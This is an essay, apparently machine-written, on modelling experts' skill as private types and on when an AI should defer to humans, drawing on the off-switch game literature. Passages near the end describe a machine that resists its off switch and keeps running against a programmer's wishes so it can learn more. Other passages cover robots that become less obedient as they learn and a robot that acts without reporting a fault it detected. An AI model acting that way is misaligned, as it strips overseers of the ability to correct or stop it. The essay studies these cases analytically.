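Goranko and Hawke show in *On the Dynamics of Information and Abilities of Players in Multi-Player Games* that players can also gain or lose this kind of ability during a game. In one of their games, a player who is unsure which of two situations he is in can find out by trying an action that has different results in each. The robber cannot do this, because his first mistake traps him. If the safe allowed unlimited attempts, he could open it by trying every code. In another game, a player needs to respond differently to two situations. A robot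 in that role would lose its ability to win if a faulty sensor made the situations look alike, even though it could still make all the same moves.

These logics explain well why the robber cannot do what the banker can, but they assume that a player can perform any action on her list. Jamroga and Ågotnes treat actions as names with no internal structure, as game theory usually does. This is reasonable for "type 23087", because almost anyone can do it. "Play the étude" could also be on the list, but the model would not represent what makes it difficult.

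### A safe-cracker, a violinist and a diagnostician

Knowing how is easiest to treat as knowing a fact in the case of a safe-cracker who has bought a five-digit code from a bank clerk. Learning the code ruled out the other 99,999 possibilities, so he now knows which strategy works. He only has to type it in, which a machine could do.

It is different if the safe-cracker finds the code by feeling small changes in resistance as he turns a dial. The code is still a fact he can pass on, but he needed skill to discover it. In *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson say that knowledge depends on skill in this way. For example, a wine-taster's skill lets him know that a wine is a Bordeaux. They regard the skill itself as a disposition to know things, rather than knowledge one already has. A machine that has learned the code to one safe from the safe-cracker would still need him to find the code to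 the next.

Much of a violinist's skill remains after accounting for the facts she knows. A keen listener with the score may know as well as she does which notes to play, but he lacks her control of the bow. He already accepts the advice to "play it with an even bow", so hearing it again rules out no possibilities for him. Under Gossner's theorem, a modeller can still describe her extra options as extra information, but the violinist need not have observed that information.

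A patient known as HM, who could not form new memories of facts or events after brain surgery, still got better over ten trials at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. His case is evidence that movement can improve without a growing store of facts, but it does not show that his skill involved no factual knowledge. Pavese, Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer point out that HM could do the task only after someone reminded him what it was. He seems to have needed that fact to start the task, but something else to improve at it. Stanley and Krakauer appear to accept that know-how is more than the kind of knowledge HM could no longer store.

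Know-how and present ability can also differ. Stanley and Williamson's side has argued that a pianist who loses her arms may still know how to play. Their opponents say that she keeps a general ability and lacks only the circumstances to use it. Either way, nobody should rely on her to perform now. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. He does not mind the smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps the packet. Susie can therefore annoy Joe reliably without knowing how to annoy him. A machine that had to choose someone to annoy Joe should still choose her. The decision to defer to someone should depend on how well that person will do, whether or not this counts as know-how.

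The diagnostician falls between the safe-cracker and the violinist. Suppose she concludes from an X-ray that the patient has pneumonia. This rules out other illnesses and lets her choose a treatment. She can state the conclusion in one word, and a machine that dispenses drugs can act on it without her training, so in this one case it works like the code to a safe. But a student who has seen the same X-ray and memorised the same textbook may not reach it. The student resembles Ryle's chess player, or Lewis's device with a full description and no template.

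A skilled diagnostician may be unable to explain how she reaches her diagnoses. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this sort of knowledge *tacit*. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his observation that people can pick out a familiar face among a million without being able to say how, from which he concluded that "we can know more than we can tell". He also described how a witness who cannot put a face into words can still build a likeness from a police kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines. So a diagnostician who cannot state a rule may still reveal a good deal of what she knows by choosing among examples. Researchers can measure whether her stated criteria match her actual judgments.

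Something can be a fact even if a person cannot put it into words. Stanley imagines a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his method and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw", meaning a left-handed opponent. What he says is true, and he knows it. A machine that recorded his words would have a true sentence but would not have learned how to box. A film of him would be more useful, but it might not be enough, since the swimmer who lost her memory also had a film.

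A person can know an easily stated fact and still be unable to use it. Ryle imagines someone who has memorized a table of road distances and can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley. When told how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle calls this "museum-possession" of knowledge, rather than "workshop-possession". In standard models, a player whose type includes the distance will use it wherever it helps, so the type does not record this difference.

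A modeller who agrees with Stanley and Williamson may include an expert's know-how in the expert's type as a fact, but should not assume that a machine that learns this fact can do what the expert does. For example, the machine should still leave the playing to a violinist after she has told it everything she can.

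## Three things an expert's type can stand for

A modeller who includes the pilot's know-how in her type still has to decide what the type stands for. In the harbour example, it was her verdict on one manoeuvre, while her accuracy was part of the rules. When a port sent a pilot from its roster, her type was whether she could turn a long ship at all. Both are ordinary uses of "type", but a machine would learn quite different things from them. Her type could also be the whole pattern of her judgments across every manoeuvre she might face.

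### A number, a verdict and a rule

Let x be a *case*, meaning everything the pilot can perceive about a proposed manoeuvre, and let w be the truth about it, either "safe" or "unsafe". Her type could then be any of the following:

- Her *judgment rule* is a function f that gives a verdict f(x) for every case x.
- Her *reading* is r = f(x), her verdict in the case at hand.
- Her *skill level* is q = P(f(x) = w), the probability that her verdict is right in a case picked at random from those she meets.

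Anyone who has the rule can work out the reading from the case, and the skill level from a record of cases and outcomes, but a reading or a skill level isn't enough to recover the rule, because there are far more rules than readings or skill levels. If only three yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether the wind is strong, the tide is ebbing and the ship is long, there are 2³ = 8 cases and 2⁸ = 256 rules. With ten such facts, there are 1,024 cases and about 10^308 rules.

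| Her type is her | Possible types, with ten facts | What a machine learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill level | 101, to the nearest per cent | How far to trust her verdicts |
| Reading | 2 | Her verdict on this manoeuvre |
| Judgment rule | About 10^308 | Her verdict on any manoeuvre whose facts it can observe |

Suppose the manoeuvre is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A machine that learns only that q = 0.9 still gives it a 50% chance of being safe. If the machine then learns that her reading is "safe", the chance rises to 90%. If a machine learns the reading but not q, and assigns equal probability to q = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the chance rises only to 70%. A machine that learns her rule can work out her reading by itself, in this case and in later ones, but only if its instruments record the facts that the rule uses. For example, if she goes by the look of the water, a machine without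 a camera cannot apply her rule.

Economists and political scientists often treat an expert's skill level as public and the signal she sees as private. In *Competence and Advice*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) model a political leader whose adviser has competence θ and sees a signal s = w + ε, where w is the state of the world (mean 0, variance 1) and ε is random noise with variance 1/θ. Everyone knows θ, but only the adviser sees s. If she shows it to the leader, his best estimate of w is s × θ/(1 + θ), which is half the signal if θ is 1 and nine-tenths of it if θ is 9.

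In their model, a competent adviser can be less forthcoming because she wants policy to stay closer to the status quo than the leader does. The more he trusts her evidence, the further he will move policy. He may therefore do better with a less competent adviser who tells him more. An assistance game removes this reason to withhold evidence because the players share the same payoff.

### When one signal beats another

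A percentage is a crude measure of skill, because some mistakes matter more than others. The statistician David Blackwell developed a stricter comparison in the early 1950s. One signal is *more informative* than another if every decision-maker, whatever the payoffs, can expect to do at least as well with it. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when adding random noise to the better signal can imitate the worse one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls the noisier signal a "garbling" of the other.

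Suppose a pilot is right 90% of the time and a trainee 70% of the time, whether the manoeuvre is safe or unsafe. Anyone who has the pilot's verdicts can imitate the trainee by reversing a quarter of them at random, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Imitating the pilot from the trainee's verdicts is impossible, because it would require reversing them with probability −½. The machine should therefore use the pilot's verdict rather than the trainee's, however good a safe passage is and however bad a grounding is.

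Many pairs of experts have no such ranking. Suppose Ruth recognises and stops 60% of unsafe manoeuvres and allows all the rest, while Clara recognises and allows 60% of safe manoeuvres and stops all the rest. If safe and unsafe manoeuvres are equally common, each expert is right 80% of the time. Let allowing a safe manoeuvre be worth 10, allowing an unsafe one be worth −L, and stopping either be worth 0. Following Ruth is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 0.4 × L = 5 − 0.2L, while following Clara is worth ½ × 0.6 × 10 = 3.

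| Cost of an unsafe passage | Value of following Ruth | Value of following Clara |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 |

With these losses, the machine cannot do better than to follow the verdicts of whichever woman it consults, so which one it should consult depends on how large the loss from a mistake is. An expert who is right more often can still be worth less. If the loss from an unsafe passage is only 2, Ruth is worth 4.6 and the pilot who is right 90% of the time is worth 4.4. A single number can rank all experts only if the modeller assumes they differ in a way that keeps their ranking the same whatever the losses.

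### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) uses Blackwell's ordering to separate a radiologist's skill from her caution. In the model, she looks at a chest X-ray, forms a signal about whether the patient has pneumonia, and diagnoses it if the signal is above a threshold. Her skill is how informative her signals are. Her threshold depends on both her skill and her preferences, meaning how bad she thinks it is to miss a case compared with giving unnecessary antibiotics.

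They used records of 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was available when the patient arrived, so the radiologists at a given hospital saw similar patients. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia, but an untreated patient who has it will get worse. The researchers therefore counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days.

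Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. Suppose Dr Adams and Dr Baker each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. Adams diagnoses 90 patients and misses 15 cases, so 85 of her diagnoses are correct and 5 are wrong. Baker diagnoses 120 and misses 25, so 75 of his are correct and 45 are wrong. Baker makes more mistakes with both sick and healthy patients, which extra caution cannot explain but lower skill can. Close-to-random assignment matters because the comparison requires both doctors to have the same number of sick patients, though we don't need to know that number.

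Such comparisons rank only some pairs of radiologists. To put everyone on one scale, the researchers fitted a model in which skill is the correlation between a radiologist's signal and the patient's true condition. This correlation averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These percentages depend on the fitted model, but the finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more does not.

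Hospitals should therefore be wary of making all radiologists diagnose at the same rate. On average, the radiologists behaved as if a missed case was 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A radiologist with that view and a noisy signal is right to diagnose more often, and forcing her to diagnose less could harm patients. In the model, improving accuracy brought much larger gains. The better radiologists spent longer on their reports, so part of what the model counts as signal quality may be effort.

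A machine that has to choose a radiologist to defer to likewise needs data on what happened to the patients she sent home, and should not judge her by how often she flags a problem.

### Ability and difficulty

Examiners have a different way of turning skill into a number. *Item response theory*, which they use to analyse tests, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

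P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The same formula can describe turning ships. A pilot with ability 2 completes a turn of difficulty 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.88, and a turn of difficulty 3 with probability 0.27. If a machine completes 70% of turns regardless of difficulty, it should defer to her when her ability exceeds the difficulty by more than ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That means leaving her the turns with difficulty below 1.15 and making the harder ones itself. With a single q for all cases, the machine would have to treat every turn alike.

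The formula also implies that a pilot with more ability has a better chance on each turn, so it cannot describe two pilots who are each better than the other in their own harbour unless the modeller gives each of them more than one ability.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, applied a model of this kind to 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI assistant. They estimated one ability for working alone and another for working with the assistant. Help from GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and help from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were good at working out what others know and think did better with the assistant, but not when working alone.

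A later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), reports statistical evidence that the two abilities are distinct. The difference on the paper's measure of predictive accuracy was about five times its standard error. Allowing for particular people who cope unusually well or badly with hard questions did not improve the predictions. This is good evidence for the simple formula, at least for these problems, but the formula needs two numbers per person. A machine should consider how well the person does alone if it hands over a decision entirely, and the other ability if they will work on it together.

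Skill can also change, which fits poorly with a type that chance settles before play. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a person whose skill, a number from 0 to 1, grows with practice and fades when she hands tasks to an AI. If she always delegates a fraction p of her tasks, her skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is how strongly skill fades without use. With Δ = 2, delegating a fifth of the tasks leaves her at 0.67, and delegating half leaves her at 0.33. Huang and Vishnoi don't present these figures as measurements of real people, and they call the single number a simplification. But if skill does fade roughly this way, a machine that rarely defers to the pilot today will have less reason to defer to her next year. This is a reason to defer somewhat more often than her present accuracy would justify.

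### Equally skilled, but wrong about different things

A skill level works well for comparing people, predicting their results and, perhaps most usefully, assigning them work. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions led to no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Unless people can learn to avoid these errors, the best arrangement is to assign cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

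But a skill level measures only how often an expert is right, not how she reaches her verdicts or which cases she gets wrong. Of the 256 rules for the eight-case harbour, eight err in exactly one case. If the cases are equally common, all eight have a skill level of 7/8. A pilot with one of these rules always misjudges long ships in a strong wind on the ebb, while a pilot with another misjudges short ships in calm weather on the flood. A machine given only the figure 7/8 cannot tell which of them is aboard.

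Real experts each make characteristic mistakes. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* reports that radiologists agreed with themselves more than with one another, and that the differences between individuals could outweigh what they had in common. Some of the error that a skill level represents as random is therefore a stable part of one person's judgment rule.

An overall score for expertise can also hide differences of this kind. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent on the same data-science task. They combined each person's answers to 28 questions into one expertise score covering seven areas, such as statistics, visualisation and communication. Data scientists tended to be fairly strong in all seven, while others had marked strengths in a few. The eight people with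 high scores understood their finished work better on average (51% against 22% on the study's measure), but three of them scored zero for understanding, having left most of the work to the agent. The overall score was therefore a poor guide to what a particular expert would understand, though this evidence is only suggestive because the sample was small and people rated their own expertise.

When a machine has to decide which cases to leave to the pilot, it matters whether she and the machine make the same mistakes. Let each of them give a probability that a manoeuvre is safe, and let both be *calibrated*, so that of the manoeuvres to which either gives 0.9, nine in ten really are safe. Here are 15 manoeuvres in each of two harbours:

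| Number of manoeuvres | Pilot's probability | Machine's probability | Safe in the east harbour | Safe in the west harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

In each harbour, the pilot and the machine each make 13 correct decisions on their own. Following whichever is more confident gives 12 correct decisions in the east harbour and 14 in the west. Stopping the ship whenever they disagree gives 14 in the east and 12 in the west. Their separate records are therefore not enough to choose between the two policies.

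*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this problem is general. Any fixed rule for turning two parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The exception is that the rule can safely follow anyone who is completely certain, since a calibrated party who gives a probability of 0 or 1 is always right.

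*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes the value of an AI's advice depend on how much it overlaps with what the human already knows. To decide when to defer, a port would therefore need a log of the pilot's and the machine's verdicts on the same manoeuvres, and of the outcomes. The log would have a gap like the one in the hospital records, because nobody finds out whether a manoeuvre the pilot stopped would have been safe.

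## When a machine defers to someone with private information

In the original off-switch game, the machine can defer to the human without a record of her past decisions, because she knows exactly what the action is worth and never makes a mistake. In later versions, she can make mistakes, or the machine has information she lacks. Whether the machine should defer depends on these assumptions, and skill fits some of the models much better than others.

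### Why waiting cannot hurt

Let U again be what the action is worth to the human, and E[U] its average. Without her, the machine can get the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits, she stops the action whenever U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

If E[U] is positive, the machine would have acted without her, so she changes the result only by stopping a harmful action. If E[U] is negative, the machine would have switched itself off, so she changes the result only by allowing a good action. She can't make things worse in either case, and the expected gain from deferring is strictly positive if the machine thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

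Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees only if the booking has positive value to her. This has probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range were −10 to 90, booking without asking would be worth 40 and asking would be worth 40.5. The gain from asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident, and disappears once Rob is sure which answer is right.

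The argument holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning were as likely to switch the machine off before a good action as before a bad one, waiting to see whether it struck would never be better than the best alternative.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who chooses noisily. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

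where β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 5, she allows an action worth 10 with probability 0.88, and an action worth 1 with probability 0.55. Most of her mistakes are therefore about things that hardly matter.

Suppose that the action is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. With β = 5, waiting is worth 10 × (0.88p − 0.12(1 − p)) = 10p − 1.2, while acting is worth 20p − 10. The machine should act by itself if p is above 0.88, switch itself off if p is below 0.12, and wait if p is between these values. It should therefore overrule her only when it is more likely to be right than she is. If it is certain that the action is good, waiting is worth 8.8 and acting is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

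They also derived a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its worth, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is larger when the machine is more uncertain and when her choices follow U more closely. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

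A designer could make the machine defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this would make it less useful. In simulations, the machine did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Another risk is that a machine with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends both on how information reaches the machine and on how well the machine estimates its own uncertainty.

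β is a kind of skill level. Noisy choice is a reasonable model of someone choosing a hotel, since people seldom mistake a stay they would hate for one they would love. It is a less suitable model of a pilot, because a pilot who misreads a current may be as wrong about a disastrous manoeuvre as about a trivial one.

### Neth's two objections

Neth gives two reasons why a machine might not defer, even if it is designed to serve the human's interests. First, it might not value new information. The argument for waiting resembles Good's theorem, and a real machine may not meet that theorem's conditions. Designers might reject expected utility maximisation in favour of a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when evidence is thin. Such machines sometimes refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general,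 so a real machine would have to approximate it. A machine that gives any probability to updating wrongly will sometimes expect to do better by not looking at the information.

The second reason is that the human's answer might be misleading. Return to Rob's optimistic case, where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Deferring is then worth

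0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Deferring to Alice is worth less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%, so Rob should then book without asking. Good's theorem still holds. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, but hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask if there are good grounds for such confidence, but points out that the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe even when designers fail to specify human goals correctly. If deference depends on the machine's prior probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

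The second objection applies to most experts, since most are wrong at least 1.2% of the time. The pilot in the harbour example was wrong 10% of the time, and deferring to her was worthwhile only because the machine was much less certain than Rob.

### A type that includes mistakes

In the models so far, the human's unreliability is part of the rules. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead includes it in her type, the private information that covers both her tastes and the limits of her rationality. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message, and the other player responds to it. In the paper's example, a human likes some amounts of butter in a risotto more than others, and her message is a list of comparisons, such as that she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5. The machine uses the list to estimate her tastes, and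 then considers replacing her usual recipe, o, with a new one, x. It can impose x, do nothing, or defer to her.

If it defers, she compares ν(x) + n(x) with ν(o) + n(o), where ν is how much she really likes a recipe and n is a random error whose typical size is σ. Benavoli and colleagues proved the following:

| | Machine certain of her tastes | Machine uncertain of her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
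| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the numbers |

If messages reduce the payoff, a machine that is certain of a human's tastes never defers to her, even if she never errs, because asking would lower the payoff without telling it anything new. In the paper's 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a machine that used only a single best estimate of her tastes never deferred. Three others that tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases and differed little from one another, although some used much cruder approximations.

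Treating mistakes as part of a player's type is odd, because a player is supposed to observe her own type. If the human could observe her errors as she observes her tastes, she could subtract them and choose correctly. Benavoli and colleagues prevent this by assuming that she acts on the noisy values. Both players know σ, so her skill level is still public, and her type adds information about the particular mistakes she will make.

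Some choices that look like mistakes may be rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a December 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, considers a human with several goals that she cannot easily trade off. For example, a pilot might have to choose between a berth that saves time and one that saves fuel. If the machine insists on an answer, she may choose the first berth today and the second tomorrow. The paper proves that a perfectly rational person forced to choose in this way can look like someone who makes random errors, and that a machine certain of her goals will then never defer to her. The researchers' solution is to let her say that neither option is better. Otherwise, a machine that estimated a pilot's reliability from forced choices could underrate her and defer too seldom.

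The follow-up also proposes a reason for the machine to obey that does not depend on the pilot's private information. A designer can rank compliance with a shutdown instruction strictly above every other goal, so that no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh it. Such a machine would stop the ship when the pilot ordered it to shut down, no matter how low it rated her judgment.

### When the machine has information too

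*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the machine each observe something the other might not. The moves and the shared payoff stay the same.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has some code for deleting the files, which is written for either the old version ("legacy" code) or the new one ("modern" code), and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

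| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. On version 1.0, the human should stop the code, because allowing it yields (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average. On version 2.0, she should allow it, because that yields (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average. The average payoff across both versions is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

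The human and the machine can do better if the machine runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The human follows the same plan as before, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. When the machine always waits, a human on version 1.0 stops legacy code that would have worked, because she can't tell it from modern code, which would crash her computer. The machine can prevent this mistake by not asking her about legacy code. So the machine should not always defer to the human, even when she is perfectly rational and has private information that matters.

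### When one party knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues also identified two cases with a simple answer. They call the machine's observation *redundant* if it adds no information about the state once the human's observation is known. In that case, there is an optimal plan in which the machine always waits. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal plan in which the machine never waits. A party who knows everything the other knows can therefore have sole control, even without knowing the whole state, because that party can do whatever the two would have done together.

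The original off-switch game is a special case, since the machine observes nothing that the human does not. Communication can also let one player make every decision using what both have observed. If the human in the File Deletion Game could tell the machine which version she has, the machine could make every decision, and the average payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The payoff would be the same if the machine could tell her about the code and she made every decision.

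Redundancy is sufficient for sole control, but not necessary. Suppose the harbour pilot is right 90% of the time, the machine's sensor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The sensor is not redundant, because its reading changes the probability that the manoeuvre is safe. But the reading is never strong enough to overturn her verdict, so the machine should always wait.

### More information and less deference

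It would be natural to expect a machine to defer more if the human learns more, or if the machine itself knows less. Garber and colleagues found counterexamples to both. In the first, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

| Human's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
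| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to always wait and for her to allow the code only on version 2.0. This is worth (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the machine to run code A at once and ask her only about code B, which she stops only on version 1.0. This is worth (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. The extra digit lets her avoid the worst outcome only if she knows the code is type B. She can infer the type when the machine waits because it waits only for type B, whereas she couldn't if it always waited.

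In the second counterexample, the machine can try to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. She knows whether she is a novice or an expert, which are equally likely. There may be few, some or many bugs, also with equal probability:

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A machine that can see how many bugs there are should go ahead with a fix if there are many and otherwise ask the person, for an average payoff of 11/6. If it cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it should go ahead in both cases and ask her only when there are few, for an average of 5/3. It then asks her a third of the time instead of two thirds, even though it knows less. If it asked in the combined case, an expert could stop a harmful fix when there are some bugs, but she would also stop a useful one when there are many.

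More information never lowers the value of the best joint plan, which is a version of Good's theorem for two players, but it can change how often that plan involves waiting. The number of messages available to the machine can also change how often it waits. In another of their games, the machine always waits if it cannot send a message, rarely waits if it can send one of two messages, and can go back to always waiting if it can send one of three.

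### One round, free questions and a rational human

These results assume a one-round game in which asking is free, the human is rational, and both players know the rules and share a payoff. *The Oversight Game* (2025) drops the one-round assumption. Its AI agent repeatedly decides whether to act or ask, and uses its rewards to learn when asking is worthwhile. The off-switch game is the special case with one round.

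Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, includes a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether a bracket is about to give way, which happens 30% of the time, but the human operator cannot see this. The grab is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is not. On average it is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot proceed. If she would also say yes when asked, the robot has no reason to take the penalty of 100 for asking, and it goes ahead even when it has seen that the bracket will fail.

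If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has seen a fault, she would stop it. The robot assigns a 50% chance to her having the preferences described here, but asking when the bracket is faulty would still gain 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. The operator doesn't benefit from the robot's information because she doesn't treat its question as evidence of a fault. Garber and colleagues studied a human with the same limitation and found that giving the human more information can make both players worse off.

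A machine can make a similar mistake about a human. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a robot helps someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. Putting the next block at the side is the only good move for the shape she wants, but it is also one of two good moves for the other shape. If the robot gives her shape probability b and assumes she acts as if she were alone, seeing this move raises the probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 0.25, for example, rises to at most 0.4. The robot then completes the wrong shape, and nothing she does can stop it. A robot that treats her move as a deliberate hint can work out the right shape at once. Private information therefore gives a person control only if the machine correctly interprets the actions she bases on it.

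### Where the pilot's skill would go

These models leave different places for an expert's skill:

| Model | What the human privately has | Where her skill can go |
|---|---|---|
| Original off-switch game | The worth of the action | Nowhere, since she never errs |
| Noisy choice | The worth of the action | β, a fixed number |
| Hotel with misleading answers | Her preference | ε, her error rate |
| Risotto signalling game | Her tastes and particular errors | σ, which both players know |
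| Partially observable game | An observation | The observation itself |

The programmer knows whether she is an expert, so her skill is private information, but it only affects how much she gains from the machine's help. Her case is not an exception, because the expert and the novice are equally good at deciding whether to accept that help. Both choose perfectly given what they know.

In the partially observable game, a modeller who wants to represent good judgment therefore has to treat it as an observation, and whether that observation is redundant then determines who can have sole control. Suppose that the ship's cameras record everything the pilot can see. From the same pictures, she judges correctly 90% of the time and the machine 70% of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, the machine's own judgment is worth 2 and deferring to her is worth 4. But because the machine has the pictures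 too, her observation is redundant, and the theorem implies that the machine never needs to ask her. The theorem is correct for two players who draw every useful conclusion from what they observe, which this machine fails to do.

The problem remains if we treat her *verdict* as the observation. Her verdict is r = f(x), where f is her judgment rule and x is the picture. Once x is fixed, r adds no information, so it is also redundant. The definition requires only that f exists, so a machine counts as knowing her verdict even if it cannot compute f.

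A modeller could get the right answer by treating the machine as if it had access only to its own conclusion and not to the picture. The pilot's verdict would then add information, and the machine would wait for it. But this model misrepresents the machine's poor judgment as a lack of visual information, so its owners might buy a better camera instead of improving its judgment.

The same problem can favour the human. Suppose the pilot has a screen showing everything the machine's sensors detect, and the machine now interprets these data correctly 95% of the time. Its observations are redundant, so the theorem implies that it can always defer to her. But its own judgment is worth 4.5, and hers is still worth 4. When skill is treated as an observation, control goes to whoever has more data, even if the other party interprets the data better.

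## Whether the reason to defer ends once the type is learned

In the off-switch game, the machine waits because the human knows something it does not. But a machine that defers only to learn should stop deferring once it has nothing left to learn, and a machine that learns quickly may soon reach that point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. For an expert's skill, the problem is more serious if her type stands for a number than if it stands for a stream of verdicts on new cases, which the machine cannot finish learning.

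### Learning first and acting afterwards

In an example from *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a machine tries to make whatever office supplies people want, and assigns equal probability to blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. When it starts on blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine can now rule out blue paperclips, but if it guesses between the other two, it has only an even chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want on their own. That is better than guessing as long as they would achieve more than half of what the machine could. If thousands of possible goals remained instead of two, they would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of what the machine could.

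But the machine can also keep running against the programmer's wishes, find out which product people want, and then make it. By its own estimate, this is better than switching off, unless finding out would take a lot of resources. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist the off switch before it learns anything more.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a milder version of this in a game with many rounds. In each round a human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. The human knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to infer her values from her orders. They proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if she never errs. In their simulations the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed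 only the orders that were best for her, which by then it would have carried out without being told.

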